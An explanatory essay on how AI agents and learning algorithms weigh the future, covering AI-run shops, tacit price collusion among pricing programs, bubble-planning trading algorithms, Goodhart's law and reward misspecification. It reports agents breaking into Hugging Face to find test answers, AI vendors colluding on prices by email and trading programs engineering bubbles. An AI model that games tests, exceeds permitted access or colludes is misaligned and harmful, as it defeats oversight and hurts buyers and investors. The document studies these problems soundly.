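In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. The model failed in almost the opposite way to the later simulated sellers, letting customers talk it into discount codes and giving some items away free. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

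In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better tools, including software for tracking customers and orders, and added a second AI agent as its chief executive. The business became profitable. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Outsiders could still exploit such agents. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that journalists manipulated an agent's pricing and sales decisions until it lost money.

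The real shop may have behaved differently from the simulations because it began with an older model, because its customers could argue with it in conversation, or because nobody told it to do whatever it took. Generosity can be short-sighted too, if a discount pleases the customer who asks for it but brings in no further business.

Andon Labs' later ventures had similar trouble. Its Stockholm café lost about $6,000 under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ordered too much stock and told a customer who claimed a 99% discount how to get it at the till. GPT-5.5 replaced it and was harder to fool, but Petersson thought it might have gone too far. It refused a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers. When asked about opening hours, it concluded that the existing ones were best because the café had no sales outside them. But the café had never opened at other times, so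 GPT-5.5 had no evidence about how well it would sell then.

The closest thing to plain impatience came from four radio stations that Andon Labs handed over to AI agents. The station run by Claude Opus 4.8 sold an advertising slot for $250, but it generally spent money almost as soon as it came in, partly on new songs. Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. But new songs are an investment for a radio station, and by late June this station had about 60% of the four stations' listeners.

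## Are far-sighted trading and pricing algorithms better for markets?

A seller that cheats a regular customer may be giving too little weight to the future, but a patient seller isn't necessarily better for its customers. It may pass up the extra profit from undercutting its rivals today because doing so would start a price war tomorrow. If its rivals behave the same way, prices stay high. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without agreement or communication. The vending agents formed their cartels by email, but pricing programs that exchange no messages can also charge high prices.

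### Two programs that learn to charge more

The best-known experiment is that of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 at the same moment. Each program knows only the two prices from the period before, and its reward is its own profit. The discount factor γ is 0.95. If a program charges p and its rival charges p′, the program sells

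e^(4(2 − p)) / [e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − p′)) + 1]

units, where the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither.

Two sellers that cared only about the current period would both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. This is the competitive price, at which neither can raise its immediate profit by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two points:

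profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. The programs reached average gains of 70 to 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. The table shows how the gain changed when the researchers varied one feature of their main example.

| Version of the game | Average profit gain |
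| --- | --- |
| Two sellers, γ = 0.95 | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Demand varies at random | 80%, or 70% with larger swings |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| γ = 0.35 | 16% |

These gains come at the buyers' expense. When both programs charge 1.78, a common result in the experiment, each earns about 0.10 more per period than under competition. By the usual measure for this kind of demand, the buyers together lose about 0.27, while the two sellers together gain about 0.20. The difference of about 0.07 is lost because some customers no longer buy.

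### The price war after a cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. Suppose each had been charging 1.78 and earning 0.323. The program that cuts its price to about 1.6 earns 0.355 in that period. In the next period, its rival drops to about 1.54, while the first program, no longer forced, prices just above that and earns about 0.25. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods.

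The price cut brings in about 0.03 and costs about 0.07 in the next period alone. In more than 95% of cases, cutting the price reduced the program's discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how patient players sustain cooperation under the folk theorem.

Punishment deters only sellers that care about later profits. At γ = 0.35, a loss of 0.07 in the next period counts for about 0.025 now, less than the immediate gain from the price cut. The profit gain fell steadily as the researchers lowered γ, from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. Some of that 16% may come from the limited choice of prices, because rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would alone produce a gain of about 12%. Buyers in this market are much better off with impatient sellers.

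Below γ = 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the Q-learning formula. The weight of a new result relative to the program's existing estimates is roughly α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.15, that is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 but 0.0975 at γ = 0.35. A program with a lower γ therefore revises its estimates faster, and may learn less well while its rival is still experimenting.

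### Threats or a failure to learn?

High prices don't prove that sellers are punishing one another for price cuts. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they put no weight on the future and had no memory, so they couldn't respond to a rival's price cut.

Calvano and colleagues later named the two possibilities genuine and spurious collusion, according to *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025). Collusion is genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

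Chica and colleagues prove that spurious collusion can arise even among programs that remember the last period's prices. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and, by chance, all the sellers keep choosing the same high price while they experiment. They learn that this price is profitable but never find out what a lower one would earn. When experimentation ends, they keep charging the high price, although no seller has punished another. Sellers can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so chance decides which price they settle on. The paper also gives conditions under which the programs learn real punishments, which can be an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough.

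The price war in the original experiment may be punishment, or the programs might return to their usual prices after any disturbance. *Beyond Human Intervention* repeated the test and suggested the second explanation. Calvano and colleagues had considered it, but noted that after a small price cut both programs first go even lower, which is unlikely if they are only returning to their usual prices. However, Epivent and Lambin found that programs also respond to a price increase with a price war, and a seller defending a high price has little reason to punish a rival for raising its own. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), this happens even when the programs have settled on prices below the competitive level.

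Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, carried out the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same game, switched learning off and examined each program's full table of responses. The original result held up, since a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Four other findings count against the idea that the programs had learned to deter each other:

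- In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same place. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their own runs and read it as cooperation restarting. It also means that the return to high prices reveals little about what set off the price war.
- The researchers matched each program with an opponent that would charge a high price until undercut and the competitive price forever after. Within four periods, 77% of programs had undercut it.
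- When programs from different pairs met, their average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%.
- The most profitable plan against a program's own partner earned 17.5% more, on average, than the program was earning.

The last finding is compatible with the unprofitable price cuts because the two tests allow the program different choices. In the first, the program cuts its price once and then returns to its old pricing rule, including its part in the price war. In the second, it can abandon that rule for good and choose every later price with the partner's responses in mind. The second result does conflict with Calvano and colleagues, who had concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little from their trained programs. Some of the disagreement comes from training, because the best plan gained 10.4% rather than 17.5% in five pairs trained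 to the original stopping rule. The calculation also assumes a partner that never learns, whereas a real rival might adapt before the plan had paid off.

Newer learning methods give mixed results. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick uses faster-learning programs that can choose any price within a range. After 50,000 periods, their average profit gain was about 30%, far below that of the Q-learners, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. When a cut was profitable, it rarely raised discounted profit by more than 1%.

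Much simpler programs can raise prices too. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that repeatedly estimate demand and then charge the price that is best according to the estimate. Their prices come to move together even though they experiment independently. A seller whose rival happens to raise prices at the same time loses few customers, so it may estimate that customers hardly care about price.

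### Why patience matters even without threats

The fall in profits at low γ does not settle the dispute. Threats only deter sellers who value future profits, but a high γ can also prolong mistakes. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2026) study Q-learners with no memory of past prices, in a game where the cheaper seller gets every customer. They prove that high prices must eventually collapse if the sellers keep experimenting, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with γ.

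The reason is that Q-learning includes expected future earnings when it values a bad choice. Suppose a seller expects to earn 0.3 in every period. At γ = 0.95, its future is worth 6. If it tries a price that earns nothing today, its estimate for that price moves towards 0 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, almost the value of its best price. At γ = 0.35, the estimate would move towards only 35% of the best price's value. Patient sellers therefore come to overrate low prices they have tried without success. When they later undercut each other down to those prices, they earn less than they expected, and both jump back to higher prices.

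In the original experiment, though, programs without memory made only modest gains, so keeping prices high there depended on seeing the rival's last price. Most plausibly, the programs learned responses that make a simple price cut unprofitable but would not deter a seller who could plan. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also reports a study in which Q-learners that experimented enough didn't collude at all.

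The dispute matters little to buyers, who pay the high price either way. For sellers, though, better learning could lower profits, when it would usually raise them. A program in spurious collusion misses a better plan, yet it earns more than it would under competition. If it discovered that plan and its rival then learned to respond, both could earn less and their customers could be better off.

### Petrol stations in Germany

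The main evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a station's average margin rose by almost a third when both it and its nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when it alone adopted one.

An algorithm could raise margins by predicting demand better, but if that were the whole explanation, a station that adopted one alone should have gained too. The increase also took about two years to appear, which would fit programs that gradually learn to stop competing.

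The timing doesn't fit the experiments well. These stations changed prices about once an hour. At that rate, Calvano's Q-learners would need dozens of years to learn, and even Frick's faster programs would need almost six. The stations may have used more efficient methods, or software that had already learned elsewhere. They may also have used something much simpler, since Chica and colleagues cite work showing that basic pricing rules can raise prices without any learning. Xu and Zhao call the petrol study indirect evidence of algorithmic collusion, which seems right. It provides good evidence that prices rise when competitors all use algorithms, but little evidence about whether those algorithms were patient.

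### Traders that hold back

Traders who know something about an asset's value also gain by competing less. Suppose two speculators learn that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and that each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units. The price rises by 8, leaving a profit of 4 per unit, or 16 each. If both buy only 3, the price rises by 6 and each earns 18. But if one buys 3 and the other buys 4.5, the second earns 20.25.

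If cheating led to permanent competition, a speculator who cheated would gain 2.25 once and lose 2 in every later period. Holding back therefore earns more if the discount factor γ is above about 0.53. It also keeps information out of the price, which moves 6 of the 12 points towards the true value, compared with 8 under competition.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a richer version of this market with Q-learning speculators who know the asset's value in each period. The speculators trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to that value, and investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset. A market maker fills the remaining orders and sets the price. The speculators can't see each other's orders and remember only the previous period's price and asset value. They still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competing speculators would.

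When there is little noise, a suspicious price movement reveals that a speculator has cheated. In the simple example, a rise of 7.5 instead of 6 would be hard to explain without cheating. The speculators learned to respond to large movements by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". This collusion also requires many investors who ignore news, because otherwise the price reacts too strongly to informed trading.

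In a very noisy market, a rise of 7.5 could easily be chance. The researchers prove that fully rational traders in such a market couldn't sustain collusion by watching the price. The Q-learners still earned high profits, through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trades have the most variable results, so the hot stove effect drives the programs away from them, and each speculator profits because the others are too cautious.

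| | Little noise | A lot of noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why speculators hold back | Learned punishment | Learning bias |
| Effect of a higher γ | More collusion | Hardly any |
| Effect of reducing noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

Patience therefore causes only one of the two kinds of collusion. Both kinds harm the market by making prices less informative about what assets are worth and by reducing liquidity, which makes it harder to trade without moving the price. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's later summary of this research, adds that collusion disappeared at intermediate levels of noise.

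All the speculators in the experiment used the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers argue that this could happen in practice because trading firms may build on similar models, and a firm with a better algorithm might hesitate to use it for fear of starting a race that wipes out everyone's profits. This argument assumes that firms would show considerable restraint.

### Traders that plan a bubble

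The speculators in that study react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a second study by the same researchers, in which the algorithms also have a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will affect later prices. The second study also adds trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

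The planning algorithms learned to push prices too far and profit from the reversal. An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

1. Good news raises an asset's true value from 100 to 110. The speculators buy together and don't stop at 110. They carry on until the price reaches 115, paying 107.5 on average.
2. The trend followers see the price rising and buy too, which takes it to 120. The arbitrageurs would like to sell but can't do so on a large enough scale.
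3. The speculators sell their holdings to the trend followers as the price falls back to 110. They receive 115 on average.

The speculators make 7.5 per share. If they had bought only until the price reached 110, they would have paid 105 on average and made 5. The trend followers paid 115 or more for shares now worth 110. The same plan works in reverse after bad news, when the speculators push the price too low and then buy back.

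A myopic trader has no reason to pay 114 for a share worth 110. Buying at that price makes sense only for an agent that expects to sell later for more, so foresight causes the bubble.

Coordinating on such a plan is harder than holding back. Once the price reaches 120, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others do. Punishment is also weak, because if someone spoils the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others have little profit to withhold. The algorithms nevertheless coordinated without communicating, through a series of price triggers. They settled on destabilising strategies when trend following was strong. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the last stage as a "crash-like reversal".

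Some AI traders could lose money to such a scheme. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language-model agents trade in a simulated auction. The agents expected recent price movements to continue, as trend followers do, and together they reproduced patterns seen when people create bubbles in experiments. A market could therefore contain both planning algorithms that create bubbles and language models that buy into them.

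Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Gary Gensler, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour. But as Goldstein explains, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't readily check his claim against market records.

Goldstein is less worried about simulations of AI than about laboratory experiments with people, arguing that algorithms can't distinguish a test from a real market. That is true of a Q-learning table but not of every language model, since the vending agents recognised that their customers were simulated. Even an algorithm that behaves the same way in both settings may get different results in a real market, where rivals use other methods and change them without warning.

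### An economy with more profit-seekers

Far-sighted firms can also make an economy more productive. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) simulates an economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 machinery makers and 100 firms that sell consumer goods. Ordinary firms follow a rule of thumb. For example, a firm that has sold out raises its price if it charges less than average, and produces more if it charges more than average.

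The researchers replaced up to 20 of the 100 consumer-goods firms with Q-learners. The learners had a discount factor of 0.95 and received their profit as reward, with a penalty for bankruptcy. They discovered three strategies for setting prices and output. The most profitable strategy depended on how many shops each customer compared and how many other firms were learning. When each learner kept its own table of estimates, the learners split into groups with different strategies, which increased their market power and profits even though they couldn't communicate.

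Total output nevertheless rose whenever more firms were learners. With some strategies, the economy also became less stable.

This result doesn't contradict the pricing experiments, because the baselines differ. Calvano and colleagues compared their programs with sellers that already competed well, which left buyers with nothing to gain. Brusatin and colleagues compared theirs with firms that follow a crude rule, which a learner could improve on by choosing its output better, even if it also used its market power. But higher output doesn't show that customers got a better deal. Since every learner had the same discount factor, the experiment also can't separate the effect of patience from the effect of learning to pursue profit.

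### How far ahead, and for whom

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead an agent looks, while the reward determines whose gains and losses it counts. In Calvano's game, raising γ from 0.35 to 0.95 makes buyers worse off because the reward doesn't include their gains or losses. If the programs were rewarded for the buyers' gains as well as both sellers' profits, the best price would be 1, the cost of production. That would hold at any γ, since today's price doesn't affect tomorrow's demand.

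The same restraint can also help one group and harm another. In the fish war, two patient countries that punish over-fishing leave more of the stock in the water than rivals who don't. If they were the only suppliers, their smaller early catches could also raise the price of fish. The agreement would then conserve the stock but harm customers, as collusion does.

A patient agent has reason to treat other people well when its own future depends on it. A shop, for example, has reason to be fair to a regular customer who can go elsewhere. But drivers can't punish a petrol station by leaving if all the local stations have stopped competing, and a speculator who sells to a trend follower at 115 may never need that buyer again.

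## Is short-term optimisation a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law explains only some of the short-sighted behaviour of learning agents. The rewards in the pricing experiments measured what the sellers wanted, although they left out the buyers' interests. Many other rewards don't measure even what the agent's owner wants, because designers often use a proxy, such as this week's sales, in place of long-run profit.

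### A remark about the money supply

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for ending its direct limits on lending. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. He attributes much of the failure to the policy change itself. Banks that were now free to compete offered much higher interest on deposits, so people held more deposits than the earlier estimates implied.

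Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In 1975 Goodhart joked in a footnote that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own encyclopedia entry, he based the remark on limited observation, not deeper analysis. The popular general version is Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

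Neither version mentions time. Short-term optimisation comes under the law only when an early result stands in for a later one.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. They describe four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The market examples here are invented.

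Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose that skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in fund managers' returns. A manager who beats the average by 10 points then owes, on average, only 5 of those points to skill. An investor who picks the top manager will be disappointed, but still does better than by picking at random.

In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a shop tries delivery fees between 1 and 3 and finds that profit rises with the fee. A program that extrapolates this trend sets the fee at 30, and nobody orders.

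Causal failure happens when somebody changes the proxy without changing the goal it was correlated with. Loyal customers open a shop's emails and spend more. If the shop rewards a program for opened emails, the program may write misleading subject lines, which get more emails opened without making customers more loyal.

Adversarial failure involves other people with aims of their own. A marketplace ranks its sellers by their reviews, and some sellers start buying reviews.

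### Eight adverts or five

Manheim and Garrabrant mention "myopic consideration of goals" as one source of error in machine learning, but don't work out an example. One example is a website that shows *a* adverts per page and earns *a* per visit. Adverts also drive visitors away, and in the long run the site keeps a share 1 − 0.1*a* of them. Long-run income per original visitor is therefore *a*(1 − 0.1*a*).

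| Adverts per page | Income in a short test | Visitors who stay | Long-run income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | none | 0 |

Showing 8 adverts earns 60% more than showing 5 in a test that ends before anybody leaves, but 36% less in the long run. This failure is mostly of the extremal kind, because short-run and long-run income rise together up to 5 adverts and move in opposite directions beyond that. A site that had only compared 1, 2 and 3 adverts would have found the short test a reliable guide.

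Running the test on more visitors would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would still miss the departures. A higher discount factor wouldn't help either, as long as the agent's rewards stop when the test does.

Now reward the agent on the whole stream of income. Suppose that everyone is still there in the first period and that only the share 1 − 0.1a remains from the second period on. The stream is worth

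a + [γ/(1 − γ)] × a(1 − 0.1a)

which is highest at a = 5/γ, up to the limit of 10. With γ = 0.99 the answer is 5.05, so an agent that must choose a whole number picks 5. It still has to learn that adverts cause the departures, which may take it a long time.

### When part of the job goes unmeasured

Economists had a theory of this problem before anyone trained agents on clicks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. An hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other more tiring, and the worker is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. If effort on one task substitutes perfectly for effort on another, the worker responds to even a small bonus for the measured task by putting all their effort into it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best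 contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

In one version of the model, current output is measured but care of an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers, is not. An employee whose firm owns the asset should then get a fixed wage. A contractor who owns the asset can have strong incentives to produce, because neglecting it costs the contractor money. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

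The fixed-wage remedy doesn't work for a reward-trained agent. A person with a smaller bonus can still care about the rest of the job. But if an agent's only aim is to maximise its reward, dividing that reward by ten doesn't change which actions are best, and the agent learns nothing from a constant reward. Including the asset's later value in the reward, which is the equivalent of giving the agent ownership, is a better fit, but it requires the measurement that was missing.

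Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when a reward leaves out something of value. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. The system's value is the sum of these four quantities, and limited space and attention keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

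Suppose the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and no score can fall below zero. As the agent shifts resources towards the first two attributes, which are rewarded, the total first rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. If the agent continues, the scores end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, but the total falls to 14.1, below where it started.

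Under the general theorem, optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually makes people worse off without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This assumes that the agent never stops optimising, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that pushing any one of them ever higher eventually uses more resources than the gain is worth. The theorem doesn't involve delay, but it covers short-termism if next year's loyalty is one of the attributes that this year's reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer can keep making gains by repeatedly switching the reward to whatever matters most at the time, provided that the agent wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast.

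Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a criticism by Neth that this model considers only proxies that drop an attribute completely. In their own model, a proxy that responds to every attribute can still lead to the worst outcome under some conditions. In their simplest case, one misjudged outcome can be enough. An agent that scored every number of adverts from 0 to 9 correctly but wrongly rated 10 highest would choose 10 and lose every visitor. These results show what could happen with an agent that reliably finds the highest-scoring option, but they don't show that a typical proxy is this bad.

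### When people react to the model

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a problem caused by the people a model judges. The model learns from honest data, and then people who know how it works change their inputs at some cost to themselves. For example, if a lender scores applicants partly by their bank balance, applicants might borrow from relatives for a week.

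Suppose an applicant gains 1 for each extra point of score and loses m²/2 by changing an input by m. The applicant then changes each input by its weight in the model, which inflates the score by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the score is 5 points too high, and doubling the weights makes it 20 points too high.

Modellers usually check a model on data that they held back when fitting it. Hennessy and Goodhart find that this check fails to detect the bias, because the held-back data also come from before anyone had a reason to manipulate them. A short advert test has a similar limitation, because it ends before the visitors react. The paper instead proposes judging each candidate model by how it would perform after the manipulation it would lead to, which requires knowing the cost of manipulation.

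### How much optimisation is too much?

A flawed proxy doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount everywhere. A shop that forgets to subtract its rent overstates its profit, but the same plan is still the most profitable.

Whether harm follows depends partly on the size of rare errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. If very large errors are common enough, the option with the highest score probably ranks first because of an error. A successor, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the independence assumption. That is a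 useful step for cases like the advert test, where the gap between short-run and long-run income is 0.1a² and so grows with the score.

Researchers have also measured the turning point in language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues. A large model stood in for human judges, and a second model learned to predict its preferences. A language model was then trained to score well with the second model. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, its true quality first rose with the square root of the distance and then fell.

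Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to this rule. In their theory, the distance a designer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons the reward is based on. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles that distance and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern closely. But the rule applies to errors that shrink with more data. If every website test ended too early, the results would still favour 8 adverts even after a billion visits.

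*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent does great harm by maximising an imperfect reward, unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. With the right limits on its capability, the agent can still improve on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. On the website, an agent that maximises short-run income does best for the owner when it can show at most 5 adverts, but destroys the business when the limit is 10.

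### Short-sighted choices that are not proxy failures

Showing 8 adverts need not be a case of Goodhart's law. If the website owner's true discount factor is 0.625, then 5/γ is 8, and 8 adverts are the best plan. The owner may discount the future this heavily because they need cash urgently or expect a rival to take the visitors soon anyway. The reward is then what the owner wants, so no measure has failed.

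If the owner's discount factor is 0.99 and an engineer gave the agent 0.625 to make training more stable, the agent still shows 8 adverts, but the discounted sum is now a poor proxy for what the owner wants. A simple check is to show the owner both streams of income, and if the owner still prefers 8 adverts, the discounted sum is an adequate proxy.

Costs to other people aren't proxy failures when profit is exactly what the owner wants. Even with 5 adverts, the remaining visitors tolerate some annoyance that doesn't reduce the site's profit. A trawler that leaves less fish for its rivals and a pair of programs that keep prices high may likewise be doing what their owners intended.

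Some agents learn the wrong lesson from a sound reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) distinguishes this problem from Goodhart's law, which he applies to training objectives that miss the designer's intent. His example is a trading system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. It may simply learn to hold long-term bonds, and keep holding them when rates rise. The agents that abandoned a sound fund after a run of defaults also learned the wrong lesson from the right reward.

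### Is profit society's proxy?

One objection is that this boundary is drawn from the owner's point of view. Societies let firms pursue profit because it usually goes with making things people value, so profit is itself a proxy. On this view, the pricing programs are a clear case of Goodhart's law, because sellers' profits rose by less than buyers lost.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) supports a version of this view. It compares a faulty reward with a contract that can't cover every circumstance. People working under such contracts also consider what their community regards as wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will have to do the same.

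The reply is right about society's goals, but it makes almost every external cost a case of Goodhart's law, which hides a practical difference between the website's owner and the two sellers. The owner earns 56% more in the long run by moving from 8 adverts to 5, and so has good reason to fix the measure once somebody points out the mistake. The two sellers would lose money by fixing theirs, so somebody else has to force them to do it or make it profitable.

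### Acemoglu's case against narrow metrics

Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, argues that AI companies are repeating the mistake of social media. In his account, they train models relentlessly on numbers such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores, which leads to cheating, overconfidence and flattery. He calls this "distorted intelligence". In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. The agents wrote in their log that the attack was out of scope, that the task was impossible and that their peers were doing it.

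The theory supports much of this diagnosis, but the Hugging Face agents weren't obviously impatient. They pursued a test score by forbidden means, and a longer horizon would have made those means less attractive only if the score reflected their consequences.

Acemoglu also says that the problem is not that models are too advanced. The results on over-optimisation suggest that the metric and the agent's capability matter together, since a proxy that is useful with a weak agent can stop being useful when a stronger one optimises it. Acemoglu separately suspects that training a model on one narrow task after another distorts its general abilities.

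He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. A simple metric isn't always hard to game, and one that is both can still leave out something important. A bank balance is both, but the vending agents could raise theirs by refusing refunds because it didn't account for the customers. A narrow domain isn't enough by itself either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. That proxy was deliberately crude, so the experiment doesn't show that narrow domains are useless. They can limit the damage an agent can do, and they may make it easier to measure what matters.

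Acemoglu's question about whose objectives AI should serve may be the most important part of the article. For a company that earns its money from engagement and wants nothing else, engagement is the right metric. Its users may still be worse off, and a more accurate measure of what the company wants would not help them.

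## What happens when systems are trained on clicks, sales or approval?

Websites were choosing their designs by clicks and revenue long before AI companies trained language models on users' approval, so there is some evidence to compare with Acemoglu's claim that AI companies are repeating an old mistake. Websites usually rely on A/B tests, in which a company shows a change to a random group of users, compares them with users who still see the old version, and keeps the change if clicks or revenue increase. A company that decides everything this way resembles a bandit program, because it acts on the immediate result and rarely learns what happens after the test ends.

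### A fault that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a fault gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked useful next to the poor results.

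Bing's executives judged its progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so by their own measures the fault was a great success. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A search session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with two queries in each, for 20 queries in total. If bad results raise the queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the user then gets tired of the site and comes back only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short test would probably detect the rise in queries per session but miss the drop in sessions. Microsoft made sessions per user a key measure for judging experiments on Bing, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

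Kohavi and colleagues inferred the long-run harm in this case by comparing the fault to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses customers to its competitors. That is plausible, but nobody measured the harm. The experiment shows only that revenue can rise while the product gets worse, not how many users would have left or how soon.

### What users learn about adverts

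*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's advertising team measured "ads blindness", in which users gradually become less inclined to click on adverts, and its opposite, "sightedness". Running an A/B test for longer does not isolate these changes, because adding adverts to a page also affects clicks directly. This direct effect is often much larger than the gradual change in users, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the site.

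The team solved this by showing both groups the same page after the test. Suppose a page with two adverts gets 10 clicks per 100 searches and a page with three gets 12. After three months, both groups see two adverts. Users who saw two all along still click 10 times per 100 searches, but those who had been seeing three now click only 8 times. The pages are identical, so the difference must come from what the users learned. If the same 20% drop applies to the three-advert page, it now gets 9.6 clicks per 100 searches, fewer than the 10 that the two-advert page gets from users who saw two all along.

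This method gives no result until the test ends, so Google added a second group that also sees the new page but is made up of different users each day. These users have seen the old page on almost all other days. Comparing them with people who always see the new page lets Google measure the learning during the test. The team tracked ten changes this way, and in each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. How it moved depended on the quality of the adverts the users had been seeing.

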